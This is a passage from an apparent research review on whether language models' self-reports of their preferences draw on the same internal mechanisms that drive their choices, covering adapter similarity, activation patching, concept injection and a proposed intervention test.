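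Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel judge that the random-weight experiment controls well for privileged access, since the weights are not in the prompt and cannot be inferred from common sense. They add that an outsider who could sample many of the model's choices could also estimate the weights. The experiment does not establish whether the model performs second-order computation, because the model might just retrieve a fact about the character.

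### What shared parts can settle

The adapter results are evidence against the simplest version of causal bypassing, in which the preference and its description are in different places. If that version were correct, similarity should be low even when reports are accurate, but the accurate adapters had much higher similarity on average than the inaccurate ones.

With an average similarity of 0.34, the two tasks could still use largely separate mechanisms. Some difference is inevitable because picking a letter and writing digits are different tasks, and the scores are noisy. Researchers could estimate the highest similarity to expect by comparing scores from one half of the choice prompts with scores from the other half. If the similarity between halves were only 0.4, then 0.34 would be close to complete sharing, whereas if it were 0.95, most of the pattern would be specific to one task.

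The averages may also obscure differences in how individual adapters produce their reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an adapter with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated mechanism. If so, the groups overlap partly because accurate reports come from different mechanisms in different adapters, but nobody has shown that any particular adapter works this way.

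The shared parts that hold the preference could also hold a stored description of it. The cross-task test switches whole matrices on and off, so it would switch on both together. It also measures only whether the answers return to those of the full adapter, not whether changing how much Bourne likes noise would change the number the model reports for noise.

Both explanations may be true in some cases. If the model chooses for Bourne by retrieving the information that Bourne likes loud machines, that information is the preference. A report that uses it therefore depends on what drives the choices, as Morris and Plunkett require. The risk experiments raise the same possibility, since Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector could account for most of a learned behavior and the model's description of it.

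Guo and colleagues tested the link more directly, although their models reported the influence of hints, not attribute weights. They paired exam questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from one question's run into the other's, one position at a time, and measured how far the answer and the explanation each moved toward those of the run they had copied from. Across positions, the two movements correlated at 0.89, which would not have happened if the explanation had been fixed in advance.

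The figure is less striking because the same test still gave a correlation of 0.53 on the version trained without a penalty, whose explanations fitted its old behavior better. Both tasks have to process the same question, so some positions will matter for both whether or not the explanation depends on the behavior. These models had also practiced giving explanations, whereas the adapters in the preference experiment had trained only on choices.

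Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the particular task instead of revealing a general capacity. This is less likely with training on choices, which gives a model no examples of reporting from which to build such a mechanism. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups of adapters, which suggests that the model already had a way to produce reports and that only the accurate adapters stored the preference where it could be used for them.

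Parts that a model uses both to choose and to report its preferences provide no evidence of second-order computation. If anything, they are evidence against it, because Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel regard a reporting mechanism that researchers can separate from the ordinary one as the best practical sign of such computation. The more a report relies on the mechanism that makes the choice, the less reason there is to think something else monitors that mechanism. Singh and colleagues would look for a representation that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing doubt or correcting itself. A model could meet Atkinson and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires a report to be accurate and to arise from the process it describes, without meeting this stricter standard.

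### Exact descriptions and coarse readings

A precise report need not come from the preference itself, because a model can repeat an exact description it has stored. *The Quine Test* (2026) had models describe themselves, then tested whether another model given the description would make the same choices on 110 questions. Descriptions of native preferences, from 100 to 2,000 words long, did not reliably improve the match. But when researchers had installed a model's preferences with an explicit policy, the model's description reproduced them in the other model almost as well as the policy text did. The model had the policy available in words, so it didn't have to examine how it made choices in order to report them exactly.

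Models can also give precise numbers without reading the quantity they report. For many neurons, Tang and colleagues' models estimated the activation from other signals, but in a test on ordinary text alone they would have appeared to read the neuron itself.

Conversely, a report can respond to an internal state but convey little about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models detect injected concepts. Some internal features respond more strongly as the injected vector gets stronger, and they suppress other features that otherwise make the model answer "no". The internal signal is therefore graded, but the answer is only yes or no. Naming the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

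Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama 3.1 70B often labeled these trials as injections, and it did little better than chance when it had to identify whether the source was the prompt or the activations. It may have detected only that something was unusual, which would make the reading even coarser.

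Attribute weights could work the same way. A model might use the representation that guides its choices but extract only whether noise counts for or against a machine. Choosing and reporting would then rely on the same parts, and attribution similarity would be high, but the report would not indicate how strong the preference is. The accurate adapters all had a report accuracy above 0.9, but this doesn't rule out the possibility, because the team selected them for that score and a signs-only report already reached 0.90 in the condo example.

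Changing the strength of one preference would test both questions together. Researchers could use choices alone to look for an internal direction that controls how much a character dislikes noise, then weaken, strengthen and reverse that dislike.

| Source of the report | Expected change in the reported weight for noise |
|---|---|
| A separate stored description | None, even when the choices reverse |
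| A coarse reading of the preference | None until the dislike becomes a liking, then a change of sign |
| A precise reading of the preference | A change in proportion to the change in the choices |

If a model's self-reports did not change after an intervention, the result would be hard to interpret on its own. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from a model's choices could alter its risk-taking with little effect on its self-reports. Such vectors may act too close to the choice to affect anything the reports could use. Researchers would therefore need to intervene in the early layers, where accurate models seem to represent their preferences.

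The more useful kind of report depends on whether the preference stays the same. If Bourne's liking for noise remains at 70, an exact stored description predicts the model's choices better than a report that says only that Bourne likes noise. If further training turns the liking into a dislike, the stored description will still give 70, while even a coarse reading will correctly report a dislike. Morris and Plunkett also argue that stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a fact for every situation.
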